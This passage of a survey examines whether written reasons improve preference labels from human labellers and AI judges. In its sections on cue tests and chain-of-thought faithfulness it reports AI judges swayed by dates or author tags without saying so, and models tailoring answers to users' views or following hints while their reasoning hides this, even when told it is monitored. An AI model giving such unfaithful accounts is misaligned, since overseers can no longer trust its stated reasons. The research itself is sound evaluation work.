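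For other judgements, reasoning first can be a disadvantage. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2025) looked at the probabilities that models give to all the possible verdicts, not just at the most likely one. They found that reasoning first often narrowed the spread of probabilities and often made the judges less accurate. For example, if a judge gives B a 60% chance of being better, a developer can tell that the pair is close. After writing a paragraph in favour of B, the judge may give it nearly 100%, and the developer can no longer tell. Liu's judges, by contrast, became less confident when they wrote before deciding.

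Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the kind of test they had previously used on people. Across six experiments, they compared about 50,000 decisions by these models, members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. Requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions.

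Writing reasons may still make a difference to AI judges in other settings. Katz and Zamir found that the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do what was just. People who write reasons move closer to the rule, but a model that already follows the rule almost completely can hardly move any closer. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o's rulings in a simulated war-crimes appeal depended strongly on precedent. Both studies measure how models handle legal rules, so they don't test whether writing reasons helps an AI judge spot an error in one of two chatbot answers or makes it less likely to choose the longer one.

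Katz and Zamir also tested models that are now more than a year old. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, whether or not the user asks for an explanation. Asking these models for reasons may only produce a short written summary after most of the reasoning is done. A fair test would have to limit or switch off the earlier reasoning, which users can't do with every model.

### Labellers who let a chatbot write

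When McDonnell and colleagues ran their study in 2016, a worker who wanted to fake an excerpt had to look for one. Today a labeller can pick B at random, paste both advertisements into a chatbot and ask why B is better. Within seconds it will probably reply that A never mentions Tips, which is true, specific and relevant. Requiring specific reasons therefore no longer does much to deter random clicking.

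Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues measured how common this was among crowd workers in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023). They asked workers to summarise a text, without saying whether they could use AI, and estimated that about 30% used a language model. Asking workers not to use one and making it less convenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. These workers were writing summaries, not justifications, and ChatGPT was still new. But having a model write a short explanation of a choice is at least as easy, so a project that pays crowd workers should expect some of them to do it even if its rules forbid AI tools, as HelpSteer3's did.

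The effect depends on when the labeller turns to the chatbot. A labeller who has read both answers, chosen carefully and wants help with their English may lose very little. One who chooses first and then asks the chatbot to defend the choice is delegating the reasons, which strengthened bias among Liu's judges. If the labeller also copies the chatbot's verdict on which answer is better, the project gets an AI label despite paying for a human one.

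An auditor who sees only the finished text can't reliably tell these cases apart. Logging whether labellers paste or type would expose some of them, but a labeller can still read a chatbot's explanation on their phone and type it out.

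## Do AI judges' stated reasons report what moved them?

When an AI judge explains why it preferred advertisement B, it may be inventing reasons, as people did when they explained choosing photographs they had actually rejected. This is easier to check with an AI judge than with a person. A person would remember earlier rounds, but a researcher can show a model the same two answers as often as they like, changing one detail at a time, and compare the verdicts and explanations.

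### Changing one detail at a time

In a cue test, the researcher keeps the two answers fixed, adds a cue that shouldn't matter, and sees whether the verdict changes. If it does, they check whether the justification mentions the cue.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. They used 100 pairs of explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair they added two sentences, one dating the first text to 2025 and one dating the second to 1950. Then they swapped the dates. Each model had to choose the better text and briefly say why.

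GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when it was dated 2025 and in 42% when it was dated 1950. Its justifications never mentioned the dates and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

The swap therefore changed the verdict in at least 30 of the 100 pairs, and in each of those at least one of the two justifications left out a decisive factor. In the other pairs the dates may have played no part, so a justification that doesn't mention them could be accurate. An auditor who sees only one justification from the batch can't tell which kind of pair it came from.

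An explanation from 1950 is arguably more likely to be out of date. That might excuse the shift in GPT-4o's choices, but GPT-4o could have written that reason down. The reason is also less convincing for the short stories, where swapping the dates still moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points.

### Hints in exam questions

Researchers first used such tests on models answering exam-style questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, which is mostly about chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their reasoning, the models defended the wrong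 answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found cases where a model reached the right answer even though its written steps contained errors, so something other than those steps must have produced the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic tested models that reason at length before answering by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study, researchers traced a model's internal computation on a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The written solution looked like an ordinary derivation, but the model had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

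Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, applied a stricter standard to 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model evidence of a user's views and then asked about something like a county vote on resettling refugees. It wasn't enough for the reasoning to note the user's views. It had to record a decision to tailor the answer to them. The share of all answers that followed the user's views without such a record is

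unrecorded = followed × (1 − recorded)

where "recorded" is the share of the view-following answers whose reasoning states the decision. If a model follows the user's views half the time and records this in 40% of those cases, 30% of its answers are tailored with no trace of the decision.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. An AI judge that looks up a customer's history before comparing two answers is in a similar position.

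Auditors also can't assume that progress will solve the problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about monitorability, meaning how well outsiders can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and reduced faithfulness in some scenarios. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it tests its models, but less in the more powerful ones. None of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

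### AI judges and irrelevant cues

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the date test to six judges, and the table gives results for five of them. "Shift" is how many more times per 100 pairs the judge chose the first text when it had the newer date, and "mentions" is the share of all justifications that refer to the dates.

| Judge | Shift, explanations | Mentions | Shift, stories | Mentions |
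|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates.

When Gemma and Qwen judged explanations, their justifications often mentioned the dates. This didn't reduce their bias, but it made the bias visible to an auditor, who can reject recency as a reason and reopen the label. When they judged stories, their preferences shifted almost as much, but their justifications hardly mentioned dates. A project therefore can't test a judge on factual questions and assume that its justifications will reveal bias as often on matters of taste.

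The judges also preferred texts tagged as human-written to those tagged as AI-written. They mentioned the supposed author in at most 2% of their justifications.

All six judges are now old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because a judge's verdict may change when the same prompt is repeated, the paper subtracts the rate of those changes from the rate of changes after a cue. For example, if a judge repeats 96% of its verdicts on an identical prompt but keeps only 80% after a change of tone, the paper attributes 16 percentage points to the tone.

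The order of the two answers now hardly affects AI judges' verdicts, though it was once their best-known bias. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of the current judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. But padding or an emotional tone still had large effects. On questions with a definite answer, the current judges picked the better response 94% to 98% of the time before rewrites that added padding or emotion, and 77% to 84% of the time after them.

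Some of this may not be bias. The better and worse responses in these pairs differed mainly in clarity, and padding a response with empty sentences or rewriting it in an angry tone may have made it less clear. The judges also turned against good answers that cited a source, but the citations were fake and some were implausible.

Lukassen and colleagues found that current judges still respond to cues. They asked for a short explanation with each verdict but didn't check whether it mentioned the cue. The low rates of acknowledgement come from older judges, and the newer models that Gema and colleagues tested were answering questions rather than comparing answers.

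### Tags on near-identical summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether a different way of judging makes AI judges less responsive to cues. The judges were five small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments, they compared two summaries of a document, both written by the same language model and differing only in wording. Two people checked 100 pairs. One found no clear winner in 94 of them and the other in 92, so "tie" was usually the right verdict.

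The researchers then tagged one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program that extracts sentences. They compared verdicts under five conditions:

- no tags
- "true" tags, with the first summary credited to the language model (the name is misleading here, since a language model wrote both)
- flipped tags
- placebo tags, which were official-looking badges that said nothing about quality
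- flipped tags that the researchers corrected after the judge had given its verdict

Each judge worked in three ways. In plain judging, it gave a verdict and a short explanation. In criterion-guided judging, the prompt also listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria to consider. In evidence-first judging, the judge had to write notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, before stating a preference. It then scored both summaries using only those notes, which it could not change, and the totals decided the verdict.

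| Range across the five judges | Plain | Criterion-guided | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties with no tags | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Ties with "true" tags | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Verdicts changed after the correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Verdicts moved towards a padded summary | 4–11% | 9–14% | 0–2% |
| Verdicts moved towards a more confident summary | 4–11% | 8–14% | 0–2% |

Evidence-first judging looks far better, but much of its stability comes from ties. A judge that calls a tie about nine times in ten has few preferences for a tag to reverse. Ties don't explain all of the stability, because the criterion-guided judges also called most untagged pairs ties but abandoned most of those ties once they saw tags, while the evidence-first judges kept theirs. The researchers would have to repeat the test on pairs with a clear winner to find out whether fixing the evidence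 also protects real preferences.

The criteria seem to have made the judges more responsive to length and confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as fluency gives a judge a way to reward assertive writing. Completeness could also give it a way to reward padding. Liu and Li's judges similarly used legal rules to justify rulings that irrelevant facts had influenced. Giving an AI judge a list of criteria may therefore make its verdicts easier to sway while making its justifications look more principled.

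The results for plain judging are hard to interpret. With "true" tags, three of the five judges chose the first summary every time, as they would if they strongly preferred anything credited to a language model. Judges with that preference should have switched to the second summary when the tags were flipped, but they chose the first in 75% to 100% of pairs, compared with about half when there were no tags. Perhaps any tags at all pushed the judges towards the first summary, although the researchers say they shuffled the order. The appendix also describes the tags as fixed in the flipped condition, so it is unclear what the judges saw, and two of its tables show the verdicts moving in opposite directions.

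Mistral-7B changed 76% of its verdicts after the correction, which is puzzling for the same reason. It chose the first summary in every pair under both sets of tags, so replacing one set with the other should not have changed any verdicts. It may have been reacting to being corrected rather than to the content of the new tags.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly when tags appeared, even when the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between lists on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). They report distances of about 0.75 to 0.81. Unrelated texts should score about 0.5 on that scale, and two explanations of the same pair should score much lower, so these figures probably measure something else. Even a sound measure of this kind would pick up changes in wording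 as well as changes in reasons.

The researchers give no confidence intervals and didn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary. They tested only small models on one task, so the study is a good argument for trying evidence-first judging on current models, but it can't show how well it would work there.

### Why a stable verdict is not enough

If a justification doesn't mention a tag, it can be faithful only if the tag made no difference. Stability under cues is therefore necessary for the usual kind of justification, which discusses only the quality of the answers. (A judge that wrote "I chose B because an expert wrote it" could be faithful and unstable, but few projects would want such a judge.)

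Stability isn't sufficient to show that a judge's stated reasons are what moved it, as Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge. A cue test covers only the cues it includes, so a judge with a hidden preference for headings could pass every test with dates, authors and badges and still give true reasons that had nothing to do with its choice.

A verdict can also be stable because the answers have little influence on the judge. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a good judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that scored 0.945 out of 1 for stability scored only 0.319 for responding to real changes. If a judge gave the missing name (R1) as its reason, adding Tips to A's slogans would be a small edit that alters the relevant quality.

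Counting how often justifications mention a cue has problems too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can mention a bias even when its written reasoning didn't drive its answer, and that some mentions may only reflect a generally cautious style. The count also depends on the grader. Gema and colleagues had two AI graders read the same reasoning, and one found more recorded decisions than the other for every model.

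### When written reasons do real work

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Many examples of reasoning that had failed a cue test passed other faithfulness tests, including over half in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when the researchers let them generate more reasoning, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

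The most interesting finding is that a hint can influence a verdict through the written reasoning without appearing in it. Suppose a judge sees that advertisement A dates from 1950, writes that A's slogans sound old-fashioned, and then chooses B because of that sentence. The sentence contributed to the verdict, but it omits the date, without which the judge might never have written it. An auditor could still use this justification to check whether the slogans are old-fashioned, but it would mislead an auditor looking for bias.

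*The Silent Judge* prompted for a choice and then a reason, as did Tapwal and colleagues in their printed prompts for plain and criterion-guided judging. Reasons written after a verdict can't have produced it, though they may still accurately describe what did.

When a judge gives its reasons before its choice, researchers can test those reasons by editing them. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a statement with its opposite and letting the model continue. If a judge has written that A never mentions Tips, the researcher changes this to say that A names the product clearly. If the judge still chooses B every time, it probably didn't need the original sentence. If it often switches to A, the sentence had some influence on its choice. The result isn't conclusive, because the judge can still see the advertisements and may disregard a statement that is plainly false.

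Davies and Bearman recommend combining such edits with cue tests and paraphrasing. If a model performs worse after someone rewords its reasoning without changing the meaning, the original wording carried information that a human reader would miss.

Written reasoning is most likely to matter when the model can't do the task without it. A judge checking a long calculation may need to write out the steps, but a current model can probably compare two short advertisements without writing anything. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. As models improve, a growing share of preference labels may come with reasons that the judge didn't need in order to decide.

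Evidence-first judging is meant to make the reasons necessary by basing the scores on the notes. The published prompt doesn't fully achieve this, because the judge can see the summaries and their tags throughout. A tag could influence which passages the judge quotes or how it scores them. When comparing the advertisements, a judge could record A's missing name but omit B's missing theme (R4). A project could prevent some of this by hiding the tags and having a second model score the notes without seeing the answers. If that model reached the same verdict, the auditor would know the notes were enough to support it.

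A project that stores only the short answer users see, and not the model's private chain of thought, may discard the part of the record that mentions the cue. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the visible answer didn't reveal the hint's influence. In 11.8%, neither the answer nor the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Projects can't always keep the full reasoning, since some developers don't give customers access to it.

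Explanations can also be useful if they help someone predict what the judge will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) asked one model to predict another's behaviour, with and without the other model's explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the wrong predictions, so they were informative but left most of the errors in place. Faithful reasons also need not match those a human expert would give. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) found that passages could score well for faithfulness and still differ greatly from the ones lawyers considered important.

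### Rules checked against many verdicts

An auditor can also ignore the judge's own explanations and infer rules from its behaviour. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs developed at IBM for this. CLoVE explains individual verdicts, and GloVE condenses many of these explanations into a short list of rules.

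In one example, a judge wrongly classified the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE uses a separate language model to generate considerations on both sides. Another program finds the words that most affected the judge's decision, in this case "cut off" toward harmful and "fish" and "cooking" toward harmless. CLoVE then drops every consideration that those words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the judge called the question harmful because of the cutting off of heads and the distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

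GloVE groups similar considerations from many verdicts and uses a language model to write a general name for each group. It keeps the name that fits the most members and repeats the process until the list is short. This produces rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y". The researchers then apply these rules to a set of prompts to see how often they match the judge's verdicts.

Across two judges and seven datasets, agreement with the judge ranged from 57% to 98% of prompts. The highest figures are less impressive than they look because some of the datasets consist almost entirely of harmful requests, so a rule that called everything harmful would also agree with the judge most of the time. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, agreement was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other.

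People also had trouble using the rules to predict the judge's verdicts. Gajcin and colleagues gave 18 coworkers either GloVE's rules or an older method's and asked them to predict the verdict on ten prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and the others 58%, while guessing would give about 50%.

Both judges in this work classified single texts as harmful or harmless, so the results don't show how well the method would handle preferences between two answers. In principle, an auditor could adapt it by extracting rules from thousands of an AI judge's verdicts. One such rule might be that the judge prefers advertisements that name the product, even when the theme is missing. The auditor could then check how often the judge followed that rule in verdicts held back from the extraction. If it usually did, a justification that cites R1 would be more believable.

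But the rule might hold only because advertisements that name the product also tend to have headings, so the auditor would still have to change each feature separately and rerun the judge. GloVE can also miss a bias if the language model that suggests the considerations leaves it out. That model has no access to the judge's reasoning and suggests what would plausibly matter, much like the strangers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment who guessed what had influenced other people's ratings.

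## Can a second reader find a wrong label from its justification?

McDonnell and colleagues found that crowd workers rated web pages more accurately when they had to copy out a supporting excerpt. They also tested whether other workers could catch the remaining mistakes. After one worker rated a page and supplied an excerpt, four reviewers each saw the search request, the page, the rating and the excerpt. Each reviewer kept or changed the rating and wrote a short comment explaining why.

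### Reviewing another worker's rating

The first workers rated 22 of every 100 pages incorrectly. Review corrected 18 of those errors and introduced no new ones, which left 96 pages rated correctly. The accuracy figures suggest that this took all four reviewers, although McDonnell and colleagues write as if a single reviewer achieved it.

| Who decided | Accuracy, relevant or not | Accuracy, finer scale |
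|---|---|---|
| One worker with an excerpt | 80% | 64% |
| One worker and one reviewer | 85% | 75% |
| Five separate workers with excerpts | 92% | 84% |
| One worker and four reviewers | 96% | 91% |

One reviewer raised the number of correct pages from 78 to 85, a net correction of about 7 of the 22 errors. A project with only one reviewer per label should expect a result closer to this.

The reviewers may not have relied much on the excerpts. They took 26 seconds on average, almost as long as the 27 seconds experienced workers took to rate a page from scratch. Some of that time went on writing the comment, but reviews would need to be much faster for an auditor to skim thousands of reasons and stop only at the doubtful ones.

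McDonnell and colleagues also had no group of reviewers who saw the first rating without the excerpt. Such reviewers could still have read the page and might have corrected just as many errors. So although a second look improved the ratings, we don't know how much the excerpts contributed.

The excerpt clearly helped in at least one case. For a search about adopting a dog, a worker had rated a page "definitely not relevant" but copied a passage about rescue dogs that needed homes. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and changed the rating. The error was probably a slip of the mouse, and anyone could have spotted it from the record alone.

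In a pilot study, McDonnell and colleagues used a different set of official TREC labels as the standard. The crowd workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official labels. That researcher examined the labels closely but never worked out why the official judges had chosen them, and the team switched to another set. McDonnell and colleagues think that recorded reasons might have explained the official judges' choices.

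### Excerpts that match nobody else's

Excerpts can also reveal doubtful ratings without a second reader. McDonnell and colleagues wrote a program that measures how much of the text matches in every pair of excerpts for a page. It takes the highest match, rounds it down to the nearest 10%, and keeps only the workers whose excerpts match somebody else's at least that well. If the two closest excerpts are 87% alike, for example, the program drops every worker whose excerpt is less than 80% like anyone else's. It then combines the remaining ratings.

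This filter raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%, and from 84% to 91% on the finer scale. Using four reviewers gave the same accuracy for the same number of paid tasks. McDonnell and colleagues expected the filter to work because people who read a page properly tend to copy the first passage that supports their rating, so they often copy the same one.

Workers typed a fixed phrase when a page had no suitable text, which happened about 10% of the time. This weakens the method, because two workers who both typed the phrase would match perfectly, and the program would then drop anyone whose genuine excerpt wasn't identical to another.

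The filter would also be harder to use on preference labels. Labellers who write in their own words can make the same point without sharing a phrase, so the filter would have to match meanings. It might then remove the most useful reasons. Suppose four people prefer advertisement B because A never mentions Tips (R1), and a fifth prefers A because B leaves out the idea of playing in advance (R4). The filter would drop the fifth person's reason, although R4 is true and nobody else noticed it.

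### Labellers who judge explanations

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four labellers to judge their own and one another's written reasons for their labels. The labellers were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. They labelled 500 items from natural language inference (NLI), a standard test of language understanding. Each item has two short texts, and the labeller decides whether the second is true, false or undetermined if the first is true. The labellers could choose more than one label and explained each in a sentence.

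At least a month later, each of the four labellers read all 1,933 explanations, with the names removed, and decided whether each one made sense for its label. According to one item, the Jesuits in Asia had made little effort to convert local people. One labeller had nevertheless marked as true the claim that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them, and had given the explanation "the speaker does not understand", which evidently belonged to another item. All four labellers rejected this explanation, including the one who had written it. Without it, the label could have passed for an unusual reading of the text.

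The labellers no longer stood by 221 of their own explanations, or 11%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still approved of their own explanation for it, and 129 of the 878 labels met this definition. (They also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. Since 129 labels can't be spread over 188 items, that figure presumably includes every item with a rejected explanation.)

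The researchers then tested ways of finding the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rises as more of the true errors are ranked near the top.

| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | about 15 |
| GPT-4's verdicts on the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
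| How many of the four labellers chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| Other labellers' approvals, averaged per explanation | 42.2 | 46 |
| Other labellers' approvals, added up | 46.5 | 47 |

The total number of approvals a label receives partly measures how many people chose it. A label that three people chose has three explanations and can collect nine approvals, compared with at most three for a label that one person chose. Adding up approvals looks clearly better than counting labels, but averaging them removes the advantage of having more explanations, and the improvement shrinks to 1.4 points.

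The best method ranked labels by how many people had chosen them and broke ties by how readily a small language model learned each label in training. It reached an average precision of 50.4 without using the explanations. A current model would probably do better with the explanations than GPT-4 did, but these results give little support to the idea that reading explanations is the best way to find errors.

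Reading the explanations was also slow. Each labeller spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining the 500 items and another 15 hours judging the explanations. Judging took 28 seconds per explanation, close to the 26 seconds it took to review a web page.

A review like this depends on explanations specific to the item. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the labels in a much larger NLI dataset. The researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% where the label was "true". They also used a program to search the whole dataset for stock phrases, and collected new explanations for the 11% that relied on them.

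Wiegreffe and Marasović note in their review that even after this cleaning, the explanations largely follow patterns that differ by label, and a reader can usually guess the label from the explanation alone. For example, a reader can guess "undetermined" from the first words of "just because a man is outside doesn't mean he is in a park." Such a sentence follows so predictably from the label that a second reader learns little from it about whether the label is right.

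The workers on e-SNLI were also explaining labels that other people had chosen, and their explanations were still mostly correct.

### Disagreements that aren't mistakes

When a second reader disagrees with a preference label, the label may still be fine. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs where labellers preferred different answers, leaving out those where nobody felt strongly. The remaining pairs made up 39% of the MultiPref dataset and 24% of HelpSteer2, once the researchers had restored the pairs that NVIDIA had removed for high disagreement. They then read samples from both datasets to find out why labellers disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes.

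| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. One labeller could prefer the long answer and write that it covers more, while another could prefer the short one and write that it gets to the point. Both justifications would be true, so a reviewer who changed either label would only be replacing the labeller's taste with their own.

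A written reason should help a second reader most when an answer contains a mistake that some labellers overlook or consider minor. If a labeller has written that a program fails on empty input, the second reader can test this and then reopen the labels of everyone who missed the fault.

The causes in the table are the researchers' interpretations, and three researchers who classified the same pairs agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). But even if the table is only roughly right, it suggests that McDonnell and colleagues' results won't carry over directly. Without gold labels, a project would have to tell reviewers to reject only reasons that are false or break the guidelines.

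Written reasons can help separate such disagreements from mistakes. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, had at least ten people label each of 122 items and explain their labels. In six of the 1,415 responses, the explanation showed that the person had misread the text, and each of those six labels differed from everyone else's on that item. Most of the other unusual labels came with sensible explanations. For one item, people judged whether thousands of people visit some wax models in a museum. The text gives no visitor numbers, so most people chose "undetermined", but one reasoned that museums generally attract crowds and chose "true".

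Labels can also hide disagreement. On 16 of the 122 items, people gave the same label for quite different reasons. In one, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the question is whether the speaker is sick of summer. Some people answered "false" because the text is about winter, and others because someone who dislikes dead plants probably loves summer. If a project later decided that labellers shouldn't guess at people's feelings, it would need to reopen only the second group's labels, which it couldn't identify without the explanations.

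In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations in both NLI datasets into eight kinds of reasoning, such as relying on background knowledge or pointing out that the text doesn't mention something. They then measured how much the kinds of reasoning used by four labellers overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the overlap was 0.62 when all four chose the same label and 0.60 when they split two against two. The gap was wider in VariErr, where the corresponding figures were 0.76 and 0.56.

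Some people who disagreed on the label had made the same observation. Two noted that the text never mentioned something, but one concluded that the statement was undetermined and the other called it false. Rereading the item won't help in a case like that because both labellers understood it in the same way, so the project needs a clearer definition of "false".

### When a good explanation protects a bad label

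A justification can also make a reader less likely to notice an error. In one VariErr item, labellers read that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether they can cost as much as $5. One labeller answered "false", explaining that the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. But the text gives only the lowest price. Two of the three other labellers accepted this explanation, though the labeller who wrote it later rejected it.

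Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with AI advice in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered law-school admission test questions, with an AI system recommending an answer. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their final answers more accurate.

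Readers may also examine reasons selectively. Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich (2011), in *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, asked members of the public how acceptable they found court decisions that came with different kinds of reasoning. People mostly accepted decisions whose outcome they agreed with, and the kind of reasoning made a difference only when they disagreed. The study measured acceptability rather than correctness, but if reviewers of preference labels behave similarly, they will examine the reasons for labels they already dislike and accept the others with little scrutiny. They would then miss mistakes that both they and the labeller are inclined to make.

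The same problem may have affected McDonnell and colleagues' reviewers. They agreed more closely than workers who had rated the pages separately with excerpts (a kappa of 0.85 against 0.79). Some of that agreement could come from all four having seen the same rating and the same excerpt before they decided. A project can avoid this by having reviewers choose between the two answers before they read the label and its justification. The reviewer's first choice is then independent, but the project needs a complete second label as well as time for the reading.

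### What to ask an AI reader

An AI system could read every justification in a large dataset, but its usefulness may depend heavily on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of refused requests, such as applications for public housing. Under US rules, a family can't be admitted if it has more than $100,000 in assets or owns a suitable home. A language model explained one refusal by citing the family's assets. This reason was true, but the family also owned a suitable home, so the agency would have refused it again even if it had reduced its assets.

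Arunkumar V calls an explanation valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. Because the rules are exact, a program can check this for every case. Three AI judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 20 language models on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how well their ratings separated valid explanations from invalid ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| AI judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | Separation when asked if the reasons are correct | Separation when asked if acting on them would work |
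|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges' ratings for correct reasons are unsurprising, because a true reason can still be incomplete. But the ratings also barely varied with whether the explanation named a rule that applied, which is much closer to the question. The judges seem to have approved almost anything that sounded reasonable.

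A project could similarly have an AI reader check R1, and the reader would confirm that A never mentions Tips. The project would learn more by asking whether B would still be better if A did mention Tips. If so, something other than R1 must also support the label, such as the character limit (R3), and the labeller should have written it down. Asking the labeller for every reason at the start may also help. When Arunkumar V's prompt asked for every rule behind a refusal, all 14 open-weight models that had room to improve gave more valid explanations.

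This result is hard to apply to preference labels for two reasons. First, every refusal in the study was correct, so the judges looked for flawed explanations and never had to find a wrong decision. Second, no program can compute whether B would still be better if A were different. The AI reader would have to guess how people weigh a product name against a character limit, and someone would have to show edited pairs to human labellers to find out how well it guesses.

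### Checking labellers instead of labels

Many projects look for unreliable annotators rather than individual wrong labels. A common method is to mix in gold questions, whose answers are already known. Liu, Cai and colleagues at Imperial College London (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold questions for preference labelling should have nearly certain answers and look like the other questions. They propose using the pairs on which a reward model is most confident.

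In a test with 90 labellers from Prolific, those who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who missed at least one. The difference was larger than with the usual attention checks, which tell people to select a particular option and are easy to spot.

Gold questions don't require anyone to write or read a justification, but they test labellers only on the easiest pairs. A careful labeller can pass all of them and still mislabel a difficult pair. If a reward model is used to choose the questions, labellers who share its biases, such as a bias towards long answers, would pass more easily. Gold questions also don't suit every task. Jiang and colleagues tried using items with known answers to filter their NLI responses, but it didn't work because people had legitimate reasons for disagreeing even on those items.

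An expert could also check a sample of each person's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate that on three datasets with many close pairs, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per person to tell careful labellers from careless ones. If a person produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert could have to redo up to half of that week's labels.

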